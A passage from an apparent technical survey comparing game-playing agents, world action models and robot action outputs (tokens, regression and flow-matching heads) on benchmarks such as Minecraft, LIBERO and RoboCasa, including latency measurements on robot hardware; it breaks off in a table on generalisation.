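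The smaller version of Game-TARS activates 2.5 billion language-model parameters at a time. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for the shooter ViZDoom, which was not in the model's training data. The smaller version earned an average reward of 14.5 over four maps, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5, 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Game-TARS also beat first-time human players in two of four browser games and came close in the other two. The browser games paused while the model computed, and the results were the best attempts by the model and by the human players.

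General models have improved a great deal since then. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Minecraft instructions, Game-TARS succeeded in 64.5% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.3% and Gemini 4 Argon in 82.7%. The researchers did not fine-tune either general model. These results cast doubt on the SIMA Team's conclusion, drawn from Gemini's low scores in 2025, that large-scale training on language and images does not produce competent play. However, Google and OpenAI may have included gameplay in their models' training.

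### From games to desktop software

The primitives of Game-TARS also work in a spreadsheet or a browser, because the operating system passes the same key and mouse events to every program. The model can write `mouseMove(150, 40)` and then `mouseClick(left)` to click a button 150 pixels to the right of the cursor and 40 below it, or `keyPress(ctrl, c)` to copy a cell. When training data was scarce, an agent that gave screen positions directly did better in Minecraft than one using the primitives. The primitives helped once the developers pooled recordings from many programs. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding image-and-text data and recordings of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%.

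The recordings of computer work included web browsing, file management and programming. But *Game-TARS* reports tests only in games and simulators, so its skill with desktop software is unproven. The closest test is crafting through Minecraft's menus, where it succeeded in 55% of tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) instead starts with a Gemini-based agent for ordinary computer use. The agent carries out tasks such as exploring a 3D scene by operating specially built programs with a keyboard and mouse.

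### NitroGen: gamepad commands without language

Video sites hold an enormous amount of gameplay, but most recordings don't show which buttons the player pressed. Magne and colleagues found some that do, because the player displays a picture of a gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program finds this picture by comparing the frame with about 300 controller designs, and a neural network reads the buttons and joysticks from it. In a test with known inputs, the network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. Its joystick readings were less exact, with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

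NitroGen started with 71,000 hours of video and kept the 40,000 in which players were active at least half the time. It also covered the on-screen gamepad during training, since the model could otherwise have read the actions it was meant to predict from the gamepad.

NitroGen, which has about 500 million parameters, produces actions with a flow-matching head. Magne and colleagues adapted it from GR00T N1 and removed the parts that process language and the robot's joint readings. The image encoder turns a single frame into 256 vectors, which the head uses to produce a chunk of 16 commands in 16 denoising steps. Each command sets 16 buttons and the positions of two joysticks. NitroGen's design is therefore closer to that of π0's action expert than to Lumine's. Adding earlier frames did not help, probably because the current frame was enough for the action games tested.

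To measure transfer, the researchers left one game out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned NitroGen on it. They compared the result with the same network trained from scratch on that game, using equal data and computation. In a 3D action role-playing game with 30 hours of data, pretraining raised the completion rate by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation tasks and 5% on tasks specific to the game. These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 61%. Averaged over different amounts of data, the gain was 25% in this game and 10% in a dungeon game seen from above.

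The often-quoted 52% is therefore the best result for one kind of task in one game, after fine-tuning. But the two networks differed only in pretraining on other games, so skills such as fighting and finding a way through a level carried over from those games without written instructions.

### Training a player on generated games

Liu and colleagues replaced human players with programs. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 41 small Roblox games and a scripted player for each. The scripted player reads hidden information, such as the exact position of every enemy, but acts only through the keyboard and mouse. Another program checks each attempt, and only successful ones become training data. Many tasks come in pairs with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so a model that ignores the instructions can't succeed at both.

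The resulting model, Script2Play, is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen that writes its actions in a format adapted from Lumine's. It trained on 150 hours of scripted play, including 27 hours of Minecraft. It succeeded in 69.6% of the Minecraft tasks, five percentage points more than Game-TARS, which trained on about 22,000 hours in total. Part of the advantage may come from Script2Play's newer backbone. In a fairer test, two copies of the same model each trained on 8.7 hours of Minecraft, one on scripted play and the other on human play. The copy trained on scripted play scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher on unfamiliar tasks.

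Script2Play also averaged 0.64 out of 1 on five games built with a game engine absent from its gameplay data, where NitroGen averaged 0.06. NitroGen's low score is weak evidence of how well it controls games, because the tasks were written instructions, which it cannot take. NitroGen's own tests don't measure how well a model follows instructions, because, as Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *GameWorld*, none of them depends on language.

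A language backbone did not supply skills missing from the training data. Liu and colleagues trained seven copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three kinds of data (combat, climbing and jumping, and dodging). Every copy without combat data scored zero in a shooting game, while the copy trained only on combat scored 0.72. Adding climbing and jumping data to combat and dodging even lowered the score in a survival game from 0.81 to 0.43, because the model kept running forward and fell.

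### How much detail the language should carry

*3A-VLA* (2026), from Tencent and Zhejiang University, tests what kind of description helps a model learn to act. During training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen predicts the player's actions, a few keywords for the current intention, such as "waypoint, safezone", and an 8 × 8 grid of the scene that marks people, vehicles, cover and items. Training also gives more weight to actions when a small network rates the keywords and the grid as consistent with each other.

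In the shooter Game for Peace, plain imitation succeeded in 53.4% of trials. Adding written reasoning and image captions as training targets raised this to only 55.3%, while the full method reached 66.4%. All three methods used the same backbone and gameplay data. In Minecraft, adding the two summaries raised success from 24.6% to 36.5%, and adding the extra weighting raised it to 40.4%.

The summaries worked best when used only as training targets. When the model wrote both summaries before acting, each step took 3.2 seconds instead of 1.1, and success fell to 37.6%. π0.7 also uses its FAST tokens only as training targets.

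The method also improved combat in six games without further training. In Valorant, the agent landed at least one hit in 42.9% of trials, compared with 27.1% for plain imitation. The agent's language backbone lets it receive instructions, but it often failed to follow them. When given opposite instructions in the same Minecraft scene, it carried out both in only 7.5% to 17.8% of trials, depending on the scene.

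### Does a player need a language backbone?

None of these projects trained the same agent on the same games with and without a language backbone, so their scores don't measure how much the backbone adds to control. SIMA 2 and Game-TARS learned from different games, and NitroGen used a gamepad and its own tasks. NitroGen shows that an agent can learn transferable control without a language model, but it can't answer questions or follow an instruction to find the house the colour of a ripe tomato.

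NitroGen still relies on language indirectly, because its image encoder, SigLIP 2, learned to recognise things by matching images with text. The experiment therefore does not show whether a game agent could play equally well with an encoder trained only on images.

The choice of training games may affect transfer between games as much as the backbone does. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that tested 120 combinations of data amount, game variety and model size. More variety helped in games related to the training data but brought only limited gains in distant ones. NitroGen similarly showed a large gain in combat, which many games share, and almost none on mechanics specific to one game.

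## PhysBrain 1.5 and world action models: predicting images together with actions

The models described so far output text, actions or both, and π0.7 gets pictures of the near future from a separate image generator. PhysBrain 1.5, from a team at DeepCybo, generates these pictures itself, using tokens from the same vocabulary as its words and actions. World action models also learn to predict future images, but most of them start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model.

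### One vocabulary for words, movements and images

*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with two extra sets of tokens, one for movements and one for images. The model learns to predict text, movements and images with the same next-token loss, whereas Gato did not learn to predict images. The prompt determines the type of output, so the model can generate a movement without first generating an image.

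A movement chunk describes one wrist's motion over the next 16 time steps. Each step has ten numbers: three for the wrist's change in position, six for its rotation and one for how far the gripper has closed. The tokeniser from *ActionPiece* compresses these 160 numbers into 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512.

ActionPiece is designed to preserve small differences between similar movements. Suppose two demonstrations need the gripper at 10 mm and 12 mm, and the tokeniser's errors are +1 mm and −1 mm. Both decoded movements end at 11 mm, so these small errors erase the difference between them. Even a policy that predicts every token correctly would make the wrong movement. ActionPiece therefore adds two losses to the usual reconstruction loss. These encourage similar movements to get similar codes and very different movements to get dissimilar ones.

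Each image target consists of a colour picture, a depth map and a mask that marks the robot's body. An image tokeniser converts each of these, at 128 × 128 pixels, into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens from a codebook of 16,384. The three grids total 768 tokens, 24 times as many as a movement chunk for one wrist. The model generates them patch by patch, with each patch's colour, depth and mask tokens next to each other.

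To move a robot, a program would pass the action tokens to ActionPiece's decoder, which returns a wrist path and a gripper setting. The robot's own controller would then compute the joint angles.

### Training on videos of people

The first training stage uses about 30,000 hours of video of people handling objects, much of it from head-mounted cameras, and no robot data. Software estimates the position and rotation of each wrist and ignores the fingers, so a person's movement has the same format as a robot's. The videos yield 31 million movement examples, 27 million examples of future images, and 24 million questions, captions and other descriptions. Another 15 million examples of general text and images help preserve the backbone's existing abilities. The predecessor, described in *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), used such videos only to create questions and answers, then transferred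 what it learned to separate robot policies.

The second stage adds about 2,620 hours of real and simulated robot data. The same number can represent leftward movement in one dataset and rightward movement in another, so the model can receive the preceding movement chunk as input and infer which direction each number represents. DeepCybo's team did not convert everything to common axes, partly because some datasets lack the necessary information.

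PhysBrain 1.5 averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of spatial understanding, planning and pointing, compared with 59.5 for the original Qwen model and 73.3 for GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting. It also did about as well as the original Qwen on 12 general tests of image and video understanding, so learning movement and image tokens did not cause the kind of collapse seen in OpenVLA.

The evidence that PhysBrain 1.5 can act is much weaker, because the team has reported no trials on a robot. They compared predicted wrist paths with recorded ones and found that the general direction and shape matched. In these tests the model received the true preceding movement, so it could do fairly well just by continuing that movement. A separate 4-billion-parameter policy that uses ActionPiece has controlled simulated robots, with 94.8% success on LIBERO and 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus.

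The team also published no ablations of PhysBrain 1.5. Without a comparison to a version trained on the same data but with no image targets, we can't tell whether predicting images improves the model's actions.

### What video might teach that captions don't

A caption such as "a hand opens a drawer" names the objects and the event but leaves out the path of the fingers and how the drawer slides. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that this is why VLAs cope better with new objects than with new motions. For example, a robot may recognise a shoelace without knowing how to untie it. This fits RT-2, which learned no new movements from its web data. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, similarly argue that language-centred pretraining does not capture contact and dynamics.

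Predicting images should also make it easier to choose an action. If a gripper can pass an obstacle on either side and the predicted video shows it going left, only commands that steer left fit the video. The model then has to infer which command leads from one image to the next, a problem roboticists call inverse dynamics. This requires knowledge of the robot but little knowledge of the task. A model might therefore learn inverse dynamics from a modest amount of robot data and learn the rest from video, which needs no recorded commands.

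*HWAM* (2026) distinguishes cascaded world action models, which generate future images and then infer the actions, from joint ones, which generate both in one framework.

### DreamZero, step by step

DreamZero, the model Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, is a joint world action model. It starts from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, and adds small layers for the robot's joint positions and actions. If $v$ is the future video, $a$ the actions, $o$ the images so far, $\ell$ the instruction and $q$ the joint positions, the model learns

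$$p(v, a \mid o, \ell, q) = p(v \mid o, \ell, q)\; p(a \mid v, o, q).$$

The first factor is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. In this formula the instruction affects the actions only through the video, much as it affects π0.5's movements only through the written sub-task. DreamZero learns both factors in one network, with a flow-matching loss that covers video and actions together. It controls a two-armed robot as follows:

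1. A program joins the camera views into one frame, and an encoder compresses it.
2. The program fills the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 commands for the same period with random noise.
3. The network removes the noise from the video and the commands together, over several steps.
4. The robot carries out the commands while the network computes the next chunk from the latest images.
5. The program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real ones, so errors in the predicted video do not build up from chunk to chunk.

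Ye and colleagues also tested whether video without recorded commands can help with new tasks. They trained DreamZero further on its original robot data mixed with videos of nine tasks absent from that data. Average progress on these tasks rose from 38% to 54% with 12 minutes of video of people, and to 55% with 20 minutes of video of another robot. These gains fit the argument for video, but the evidence is weak because the standard errors are 8 to 10 points and no control model had the same extra training without the new videos.

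### GameWAM: predicting the screen and the controls

*GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Minecraft and the shooter ViZDoom. The model has one network for video and one for keyboard and mouse actions. Both read the same encoded past frames, but neither reads the other's unfinished output. Training on video therefore improves the encoding that the action network uses, and the model can skip generating video during play.

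GameWAM uses flow matching to generate a number for every key and mouse control, then rounds each key's number to pressed or released, whereas Lumine writes key names. A mouse movement turns the camera during play but moves a cursor in a menu, so the model has a separate output branch for each situation and chooses between them at every time step. Like Diffusion Policy, it carries out only the first part of each predicted sequence.

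The starting noise can bias these actions. When the program reused the same noise for successive predictions, some noise samples kept the camera turning in one direction, sometimes until the character spun in place. The researchers traced this to the slowly varying part of the noise, which steered the camera even when the images and instruction stayed the same.

### Speed, false predictions and weak language

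Generating video is slow. A simple version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one processor to compute a chunk lasting 1.6 seconds. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly by reusing earlier calculations and storing numbers more compactly, but the model still needs two NVIDIA GB200 data-centre processors. Skipping the video during operation would save little time at this size, because computing time depends mostly on the number of denoising steps and network layers.

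Fewer denoising steps save time but can make the actions worse. Cutting the steps from four to one reduced progress in clearing a table from 83% to 52%. A version trained to predict actions from a still-noisy video reached 74% with one step.

A world action model can also predict a future that looks convincing but is physically wrong. The video might show a drawer sliding open although the gripper never touched the handle. Hou and colleagues point out that a plausible video is of little use for control if its events do not follow from the robot's actions. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistaken video, which the robot then acted out. A 5-billion-parameter version made more of these mistakes and reached 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

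Video generators can also be poor at following instructions. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave several of them photographs with instructions for a robot, and had a GPT-based evaluator judge the resulting videos. Wan2.1 followed 4% of the 50 instructions. Their own model, VPP2, is Wan2.1 trained further on videos of people and robots handling objects, and it followed 90%. A vision-language model wrote captions for the training videos, specifying which hand or gripper moves, which object it handles and how.

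Each of VPP2's training clips showed a complete action. When the model instead learned to predict a fixed length of video, which might end before the captioned action did, its score fell to 42%. VPP2 also relies on a vision-language model to divide a request into detailed sub-tasks while the robot is running. Adding such a planner raised success from 28% to 58% on five groups of simulated tasks from RoboDojo, which partly makes up for VPP2's weakness in language. VPP2 is also fairly fast, taking 0.22 seconds to compute a two-second chunk because it generates the video in one step.

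### Comparing video backbones with language backbones

Ye and colleagues matched both model size and robot data in one comparison. They took vision-language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, kept the first half of the layers and attached action heads, to match the 5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DreamZero in size. All the models trained on the same 500 hours of varied demonstrations for the same number of steps. The table shows this comparison for the larger size and three less closely matched ones. The first two rows give average task progress, and the others success rates.

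| Test | Video-based model | Language-based model | Same size? | Same robot or game data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pick-and-place in new places (Ye and colleagues) | DreamZero: 50% | Halved vision-language model: 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar tasks in new places (Ye and colleagues) | DreamZero, trained longer: 62% | Best VLA with earlier robot training: 27% | No | No, the VLA had more |
| Various tasks on a real ALOHA robot, without task-specific training (Guo and colleagues) | VPP2: 58.5% | π0.5: 40.0% | No | Only the ALOHA data |
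| Minecraft instructions (Liu and colleagues) | GameWAM: 46.6% | Game-TARS: 42.5% and 64.5% (two versions) | No | No |

The matched comparison favours DreamZero by a wide margin, but the backbones' pretraining data was not the only difference. DreamZero's developers built the vision-language versions themselves, with half the layers removed. DreamZero also learned more from each demonstration, because it was trained to predict future frames as well as commands. Comparing it with a vision-language model that is also trained to predict images, as PhysBrain 1.5 is, would help separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the extra training target.

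The zero result suggests that language backbones need more robot data or more repetitive demonstrations to learn these skills, since VLAs with thousands of hours of earlier robot training made some progress. On tasks absent from the DROID training data, DreamZero had a small absolute lead, succeeding in 9 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5.

VPP2's lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret because VPP2 is several times larger, was trained on many more videos and used a planner. Fast-WAM also learns from video but does not generate it while the robot is running. In the same test, its 14-billion-parameter version succeeded 20.5% of the time, about half as often as π0.5.

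Guo and colleagues also report results on LIBERO-OOD, which recombines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks. π0.5 scored 26.8%, while Fast-WAM and two other video-based policies scored at most 10.5%. All four had scored about 97% or more on the standard LIBERO tasks. VPP2 reached 63.9% on LIBERO-OOD. A video backbone therefore doesn't guarantee better generalisation, and its training seems to matter a great deal.

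In Minecraft, GameWAM did best in menus, where it succeeded in 60% of tasks, compared with 39% and 55% for the two versions of Game-TARS. It did worst in combat, where it succeeded in 32% of tasks, compared with 38% and 66%. If knowledge of motion were its main advantage, we would expect it to do better in combat than in menus. However, GameWAM's training data included scripted demonstrations of menu use, which probably explain part of its success there.

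## Action tokens against separate action heads in controlled experiments

Most comparisons of action tokens with action heads, like most comparisons of video and language backbones, use models that also differ in size, data and training. Several groups have since trained both kinds of output on one backbone with the same robot data. In these experiments, some token-based models came close to those with heads on the standard LIBERO tasks, but heads usually did better elsewhere. Heads also tended to produce a chunk of movement faster. However, FAST was the only action tokeniser in two of the three main accuracy studies, and a better tokeniser removes much of the accuracy gap.

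### Why published scores mislead

OpenVLA scored 76.5% on LIBERO and OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with the same backbone, so it is tempting to credit the regression head. But OFT, the training recipe that *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* introduced in 2025, changed three things at once:

- The backbone processes all the action positions in one pass instead of decoding one token after another.
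- The model predicts a chunk of actions (eight time steps on LIBERO) instead of a single step.
- A small network converts the backbone's internal state at those positions into continuous numbers.

Training minimises the average absolute error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left|\hat a_{t,d} - a_{t,d}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the number of time steps in the chunk, $D$ the count of numbers per command, $\hat a$ the prediction and $a$ the demonstration. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of VLAs on a UR5 arm, puts the reported speed-up from parallel decoding and chunks at up to 26 times. OpenVLA-OFT also matched or beat π0 and another diffusion-based model, RDT-1B, on a two-armed robot, although OpenVLA had seen no such robots in pretraining. This made simple regression a serious option for large models, but the overall gain doesn't show how much the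 continuous output contributed.

Systems from different developers are even harder to compare. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that these systems differ in backbone, robot data, action format, chunk length and tuning for each benchmark. Pretraining their own regression model on Open X-Embodiment lowered its success rate on RoboCasa's humanoid tasks from 53.8% to 27.8%. That is a drop of 26 points, while the largest difference between output methods on the same tasks was 8.8 points. A difference in pretraining data can therefore easily hide the effect of the output method or be mistaken for it.

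### Four outputs on one backbone

In their main comparison, Ye and colleagues tested four versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, each with a different action output: FAST tokens, a small regression network like OpenVLA-OFT's, a flow-matching head modelled on GR00T's, and another modelled on π0's. Each version received only images and an instruction. None had earlier robot training, and all used the same data and settings.

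| Output | LIBERO (Spatial / Object / Goal / Long) | WidowX arm | Google robot | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | 98.3 / 98.4 / 97.3 / 91.6 | 35.6 | 60.1 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Regression | 99.0 / 99.8 / 98.5 / 94.1 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
| Flow matching, GR00T style | 98.9 / 99.6 / 98.4 / 95.3 | 65.3 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 52.8 |
| Flow matching, π0 style | 98.0 / 99.2 / 98.2 / 93.6 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |

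All figures are success rates in percent. The table lists the four LIBERO suites separately because the averages printed in *StarVLA-α* are up to 1.4 points higher than the averages calculated from the suite scores.

FAST tokens nearly matched the three continuous heads on LIBERO but reached only about half their success rate on the WidowX arm. LIBERO leaves little room for differences because every version succeeds in more than 90% of trials and the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The three heads scored within two points of each other on every benchmark in the table except RoboCasa, where the regression head did best. Ye and colleagues conclude that the choice of continuous head matters little when the backbone is strong.

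### Starting weights can reverse the ranking

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, trained 63 configurations of a model that combines the SigLIP 2 image encoder with the language model Qwen2.5. They trained each action head on DROID while the backbone stayed frozen, then trained the whole model on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. Each score comes from about 1,000 trials. These are the results for the largest standard configuration:

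| Output | Starting weights of the head | Passes through the head | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | No separate head | – | 57.7% |
| Regression, small feed-forward network | Random | 1 | 79.0% |
| Regression, transformer | Random | 1 | 72.7% |
| Regression, transformer | Random | 4 | 74.8% |
| Regression, transformer | Copied from the backbone | 1 | 79.8% |
| Regression, transformer | Copied from the backbone | 4 | 79.6% |
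| Flow matching, transformer | Random | 4 | 77.4% |
| Flow matching, transformer | Copied from the backbone | 4 | 75.2% |

The copied heads start with the weights of the language model's last four layers. For single-pass regression, copying these weights raised success by 7.1 points without slowing the model.

Copying weights also reversed the ranking of the two losses. With random starting weights and four passes, flow matching beat regression by 2.6 points, but with copied weights it lost by 4.4 points. Results from only one kind of starting weights could therefore have favored either loss, depending on the kind.

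Sun and colleagues attribute this to what a new head has to learn. Their transformer heads attend to the keys and values that the backbone computes for the images and instruction. A randomly initialized head must learn which of these to attend to while also learning to move the arm. Refining the action over several passes may partly make up for poorly learned attention. Copied layers come from a network that already attends to such keys and values, so the extra passes have less to correct. The small feed-forward network takes the backbone's final internal state directly and needs no attention of its own, which could explain why it almost matched the best head.

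Some measurements fit this account. Over 128 trials, half with each kind of head, the copied head directed about 23% of its attention to the instruction and the random head about 6%. But attention figures can't show that better reading of the instruction caused the higher success rate. The reversal is also less certain for flow matching than for regression. The random flow-matching head had extra parameters that adjusted each layer to the current noise level, and the copied layers had no equivalent, so the two heads differed in structure as well as in starting weights.

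One training run each is not enough to tell whether the one-pass copied head (79.8%) is better than the small feed-forward network (79.0%). Sun and colleagues therefore trained both models with five random seeds, and the copied head scored higher with every seed, averaging 79.0% against 77.9%. On a simulated WidowX arm, copying raised success from 54.2% to 61.5%. This gain is similar to the one on LIBERO-Plus, but with 96 trials per model, it could by itself be due to chance.

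FAST's deficit of at least 15 points is much larger than this variation. The deficit was concentrated in a few kinds of change. With a moved camera, FAST succeeded in 28% of trials, the small regression network in 54% and the copied head in 68%. With new backgrounds, FAST succeeded in 88%. Sun and colleagues suggest that decoding token by token loses spatial information, but they did not test this separately.

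### How much of the deficit comes from FAST?

Sun and colleagues' set-up may have put FAST at a disadvantage. The DROID pretraining stage trained only the action head, and a model that outputs FAST tokens has no separate head, so it probably gained little from that stage. Without DROID pretraining, the flow-matching head fell from 77.4% to 55.8%, slightly below FAST's score, so the missing pretraining could explain FAST's deficit against flow matching. It would not explain FAST's deficit against the small regression network, which fell only to 76.9% without DROID.

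Chunk length may also have contributed. The models predicted chunks of eight time steps, or 0.4 seconds on LIBERO, while FAST was designed for chunks of about a second. Shorter chunks contain less repetition for FAST to compress.

FAST also depended more on the size of the language model. Enlarging Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters raised FAST's success rate from 39.1% to 57.7%, and the small regression network's from 71.6% to 79.0%. This fits the earlier signs that FAST does poorly with small backbones. A larger backbone might narrow the gap further, but Sun and colleagues did not test FAST with the 7-billion-parameter version.

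Jawaid and colleagues varied the tokeniser as well as the output. They added a flow-matching head to each of their two 450-million-parameter VLAs, one trained with NAT tokens and the other with FAST+. They trained the heads with knowledge insulation.

| Tokens used in training | What moves the robot | LIBERO | Meta-World | RoboMimic | RoboCasa | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | Tokens | 90.8% | 22.8% | 81.2% | 50.9% | 61.4% |
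| NAT | Flow-matching head | 89.2% | 45.7% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| FAST+ | Tokens | 62.0% | 20.9% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| FAST+ | Flow-matching head | 89.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 71.4% |

The action head outperformed tokens by 34 points with FAST+ and by 12 points with NAT, so changing the tokeniser removed almost two thirds of the gap. The experiments by Ye, Sun and their colleagues show that FAST is a weak way to control a robot under their conditions, but not how NAT tokens, written digits or other formats would have done on the same backbones.

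Even the remaining 12 points can't be attributed to the head alone. The models with a flow-matching head had an additional training stage of about 24,000 steps and used different learning rates. The gap was also widest on Meta-World, where the commands occupy only about a fifth of the range that the tokeniser covers, which makes any error in the decoded movement about five times larger relative to the movement. Rescaling the commands might improve the token models' results there, but Jawaid and colleagues did not try it.

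Action tokens can be useful in training even when they control a robot poorly. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a later study from the StarVLA project, used one Qwen3-VL backbone and changed the action output between robot pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining with FAST tokens slightly improved a flow-matching head added afterwards, while a model that kept its FAST output did much worse. Pretraining with regression helped a later regression head but transferred poorly to flow-matching heads. The researchers think a backbone trained with a single continuous head arranges its information to suit that head. The results support π0.7's use of tokens for training only, but they don't show which kind of pretraining is better overall, because the FAST and regression experiments used different benchmarks.

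### Where the time goes on robot hardware

A slow output can cancel an accuracy advantage once the scene starts moving. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 open models on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed to fit on a robot. They divided each prediction into seven stages, including image encoding, processing of the images and instruction by the language model, and action generation. The last of these takes approximately

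$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N\,t,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs that have to happen one after another and $t$ is the time per run. VLA-0 wrote 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each, or 6.2 seconds in total. A regression head needs only one run.

| Model | Output | Time per prediction | Actions predicted | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 250 ms | 8 | 31 ms |
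| π0.5 | Flow matching | 405 ms | 50 | 8 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | Flow matching | 553 ms | 10 | 55 ms |
| π0-FAST | FAST tokens | 989 ms | 10 | 99 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | Action tokens | 1,275 ms | 10 | 128 ms |
| VLA-0 | Digits | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms |

LIBERO's simulated arm carries out an action every 50 milliseconds, so a model keeps up only if its time per action is below that. Time per action favours models that produce long chunks of actions. π0.5 looks fastest because it produces 50 actions at once, but if the robot carries out all of them, it moves for 2.5 seconds without using a new image.

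The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in speed on the Jetson. OpenVLA-OFT has about twice as many parameters as VLA-0 but was 25 times faster. Its regression head took 2 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time went into processing the images and instruction.

MolmoAct2 gives the cleanest comparison because the same weights can produce actions either way. Flow matching was 2.3 times faster than tokens. Xu and colleagues then switched on a standard optimisation that records the graphics processor's instructions once and replays them. This cut the time to 288 milliseconds for flow matching but only to 1,129 for tokens, making flow matching almost four times faster. Prediction times also varied more with tokens. Across 24 images from one episode, the slowest and fastest predictions differed by 122% of the median time, compared with 5% for flow matching. A robot that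 must always have its next command ready has to allow for the slowest predictions.

Software support adds to the advantage of separate action heads. With specialised software, 4-bit weights and a slightly smaller workload, π0.5 took 44 milliseconds instead of 318. Of the 18 models, the software supported only π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which both use flow matching.

On a fast consumer graphics card, Sun and colleagues measured about 40 milliseconds to produce a complete action chunk with a regression head and 54 with a flow-matching head. FAST was nearly five times slower than the heads. Regression was the fastest option and, in their tests, at least as accurate as the others.

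Streaming tokens can shorten the delay before the first movement. In Jawaid and colleagues' tests on another consumer graphics card, NAT produced its first eight commands in 19 milliseconds and its complete chunk in 40. The flow-matching head took 42 milliseconds to produce a chunk, and FAST+ took 98.

The advantage may be smaller in larger models. Jawaid and colleagues timed the same number of decoding steps on π0.5's language model, without training it to use NAT. The first four tokens took 69 milliseconds and all 14 took 135, while π0.5's own flow-matching head needed 73 milliseconds for a whole chunk. The remaining tokens would still arrive before the robot finished the first eight commands. The team did not time a regression head, which would probably be faster than flow matching here too.

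### Why regression works, and where it should fail

Regression's averaging problem, as in the example of two routes around an obstacle, arises only if the training data contains different actions for the same situation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) introduced a test for such conflicts. The test detected few in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where regression remained competitive.

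One likely reason is that the current image usually determines which route to take. Once the gripper is a few centimetres left of the obstacle, almost every demonstration from that position continues left. The demonstrations conflict only near the point where the routes separate. *MARS Policy* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that a policy needs to represent several options only at certain moments.

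Flow matching may also make less use of its ability to choose than its design suggests. Only the random starting noise lets it pick a route, and *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* identifies a limit on this choice. Suppose a function $f$ turns the starting noise $z$ into an action, and its output can't change faster than a constant $K$ allows:

$$|f(z)-f(z')| \le K\,|z-z'|.$$

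If −1 means left and +1 means right, the range of noise values over which $f$ moves from one to the other is at least $2/K$ wide, and every value inside it produces an action between the routes. With $K = 4$, the minimum width is 0.5, and a range that wide centred on zero contains about 20% of samples from a standard bell curve. Training methods that keep a network smooth lower $K$, so they tend to suppress the choice between routes. This could be one reason all the samples in Pan and colleagues' Push-T test went to the same side.

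Regression should still fail where demonstrations really conflict. Inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put the gripper in a given place, is a standard example. Take a flat arm with two 30 cm links and a target 42 cm straight ahead. The arm can reach it with the shoulder at +45° and the elbow at −90°, or with both signs reversed. If half the demonstrations use each solution, the average is 0° for both joints, which straightens the arm and puts the gripper 18 cm beyond the target. A model that commands the gripper's position instead of the joint angles avoids this particular conflict.

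People can also disagree about which of two identical cups to pick up, or which end of a towel to fold first. A benchmark whose demonstrations come from a script or one careful operator contains few such disagreements. The simulated tasks used by Ye and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues therefore favour regression, and neither group compared the different outputs on a physical robot.

Regression heads are probably also weaker on tasks that require high precision. Pan and colleagues found a clear advantage for flow matching on only a few tasks, all of which required high precision, and Sun and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for such tasks. A regression head also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a grasp fails and the arm returns to nearly the same position, the robot will probably repeat the mistake, whereas a policy that samples its actions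 might try something different.

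## How well these models handle new objects, tasks and robots

On the standard LIBERO tasks, recent models often succeed in more than 90% of trials, whether they output tokens or continuous commands. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these tests use the same instructions, objects and goals as the training data, and change only the objects' starting positions, by amounts that are hard to see. Robots in homes face much larger changes, and knowledge from the web can help with only some of them.

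### What the backbone can supply

| What is new | Example | What a pretrained backbone could supply | What has to come from action data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dim light, or a moved camera | Recognising the same cup | How the arm has to move when the view has changed |
| Wording | "Set the spoon on the cloth" | Knowing that the request is the same | Little, if the movement stays the same |
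| Object | A star fruit instead of an apple | Knowing what a star fruit looks like | How to grip that shape |
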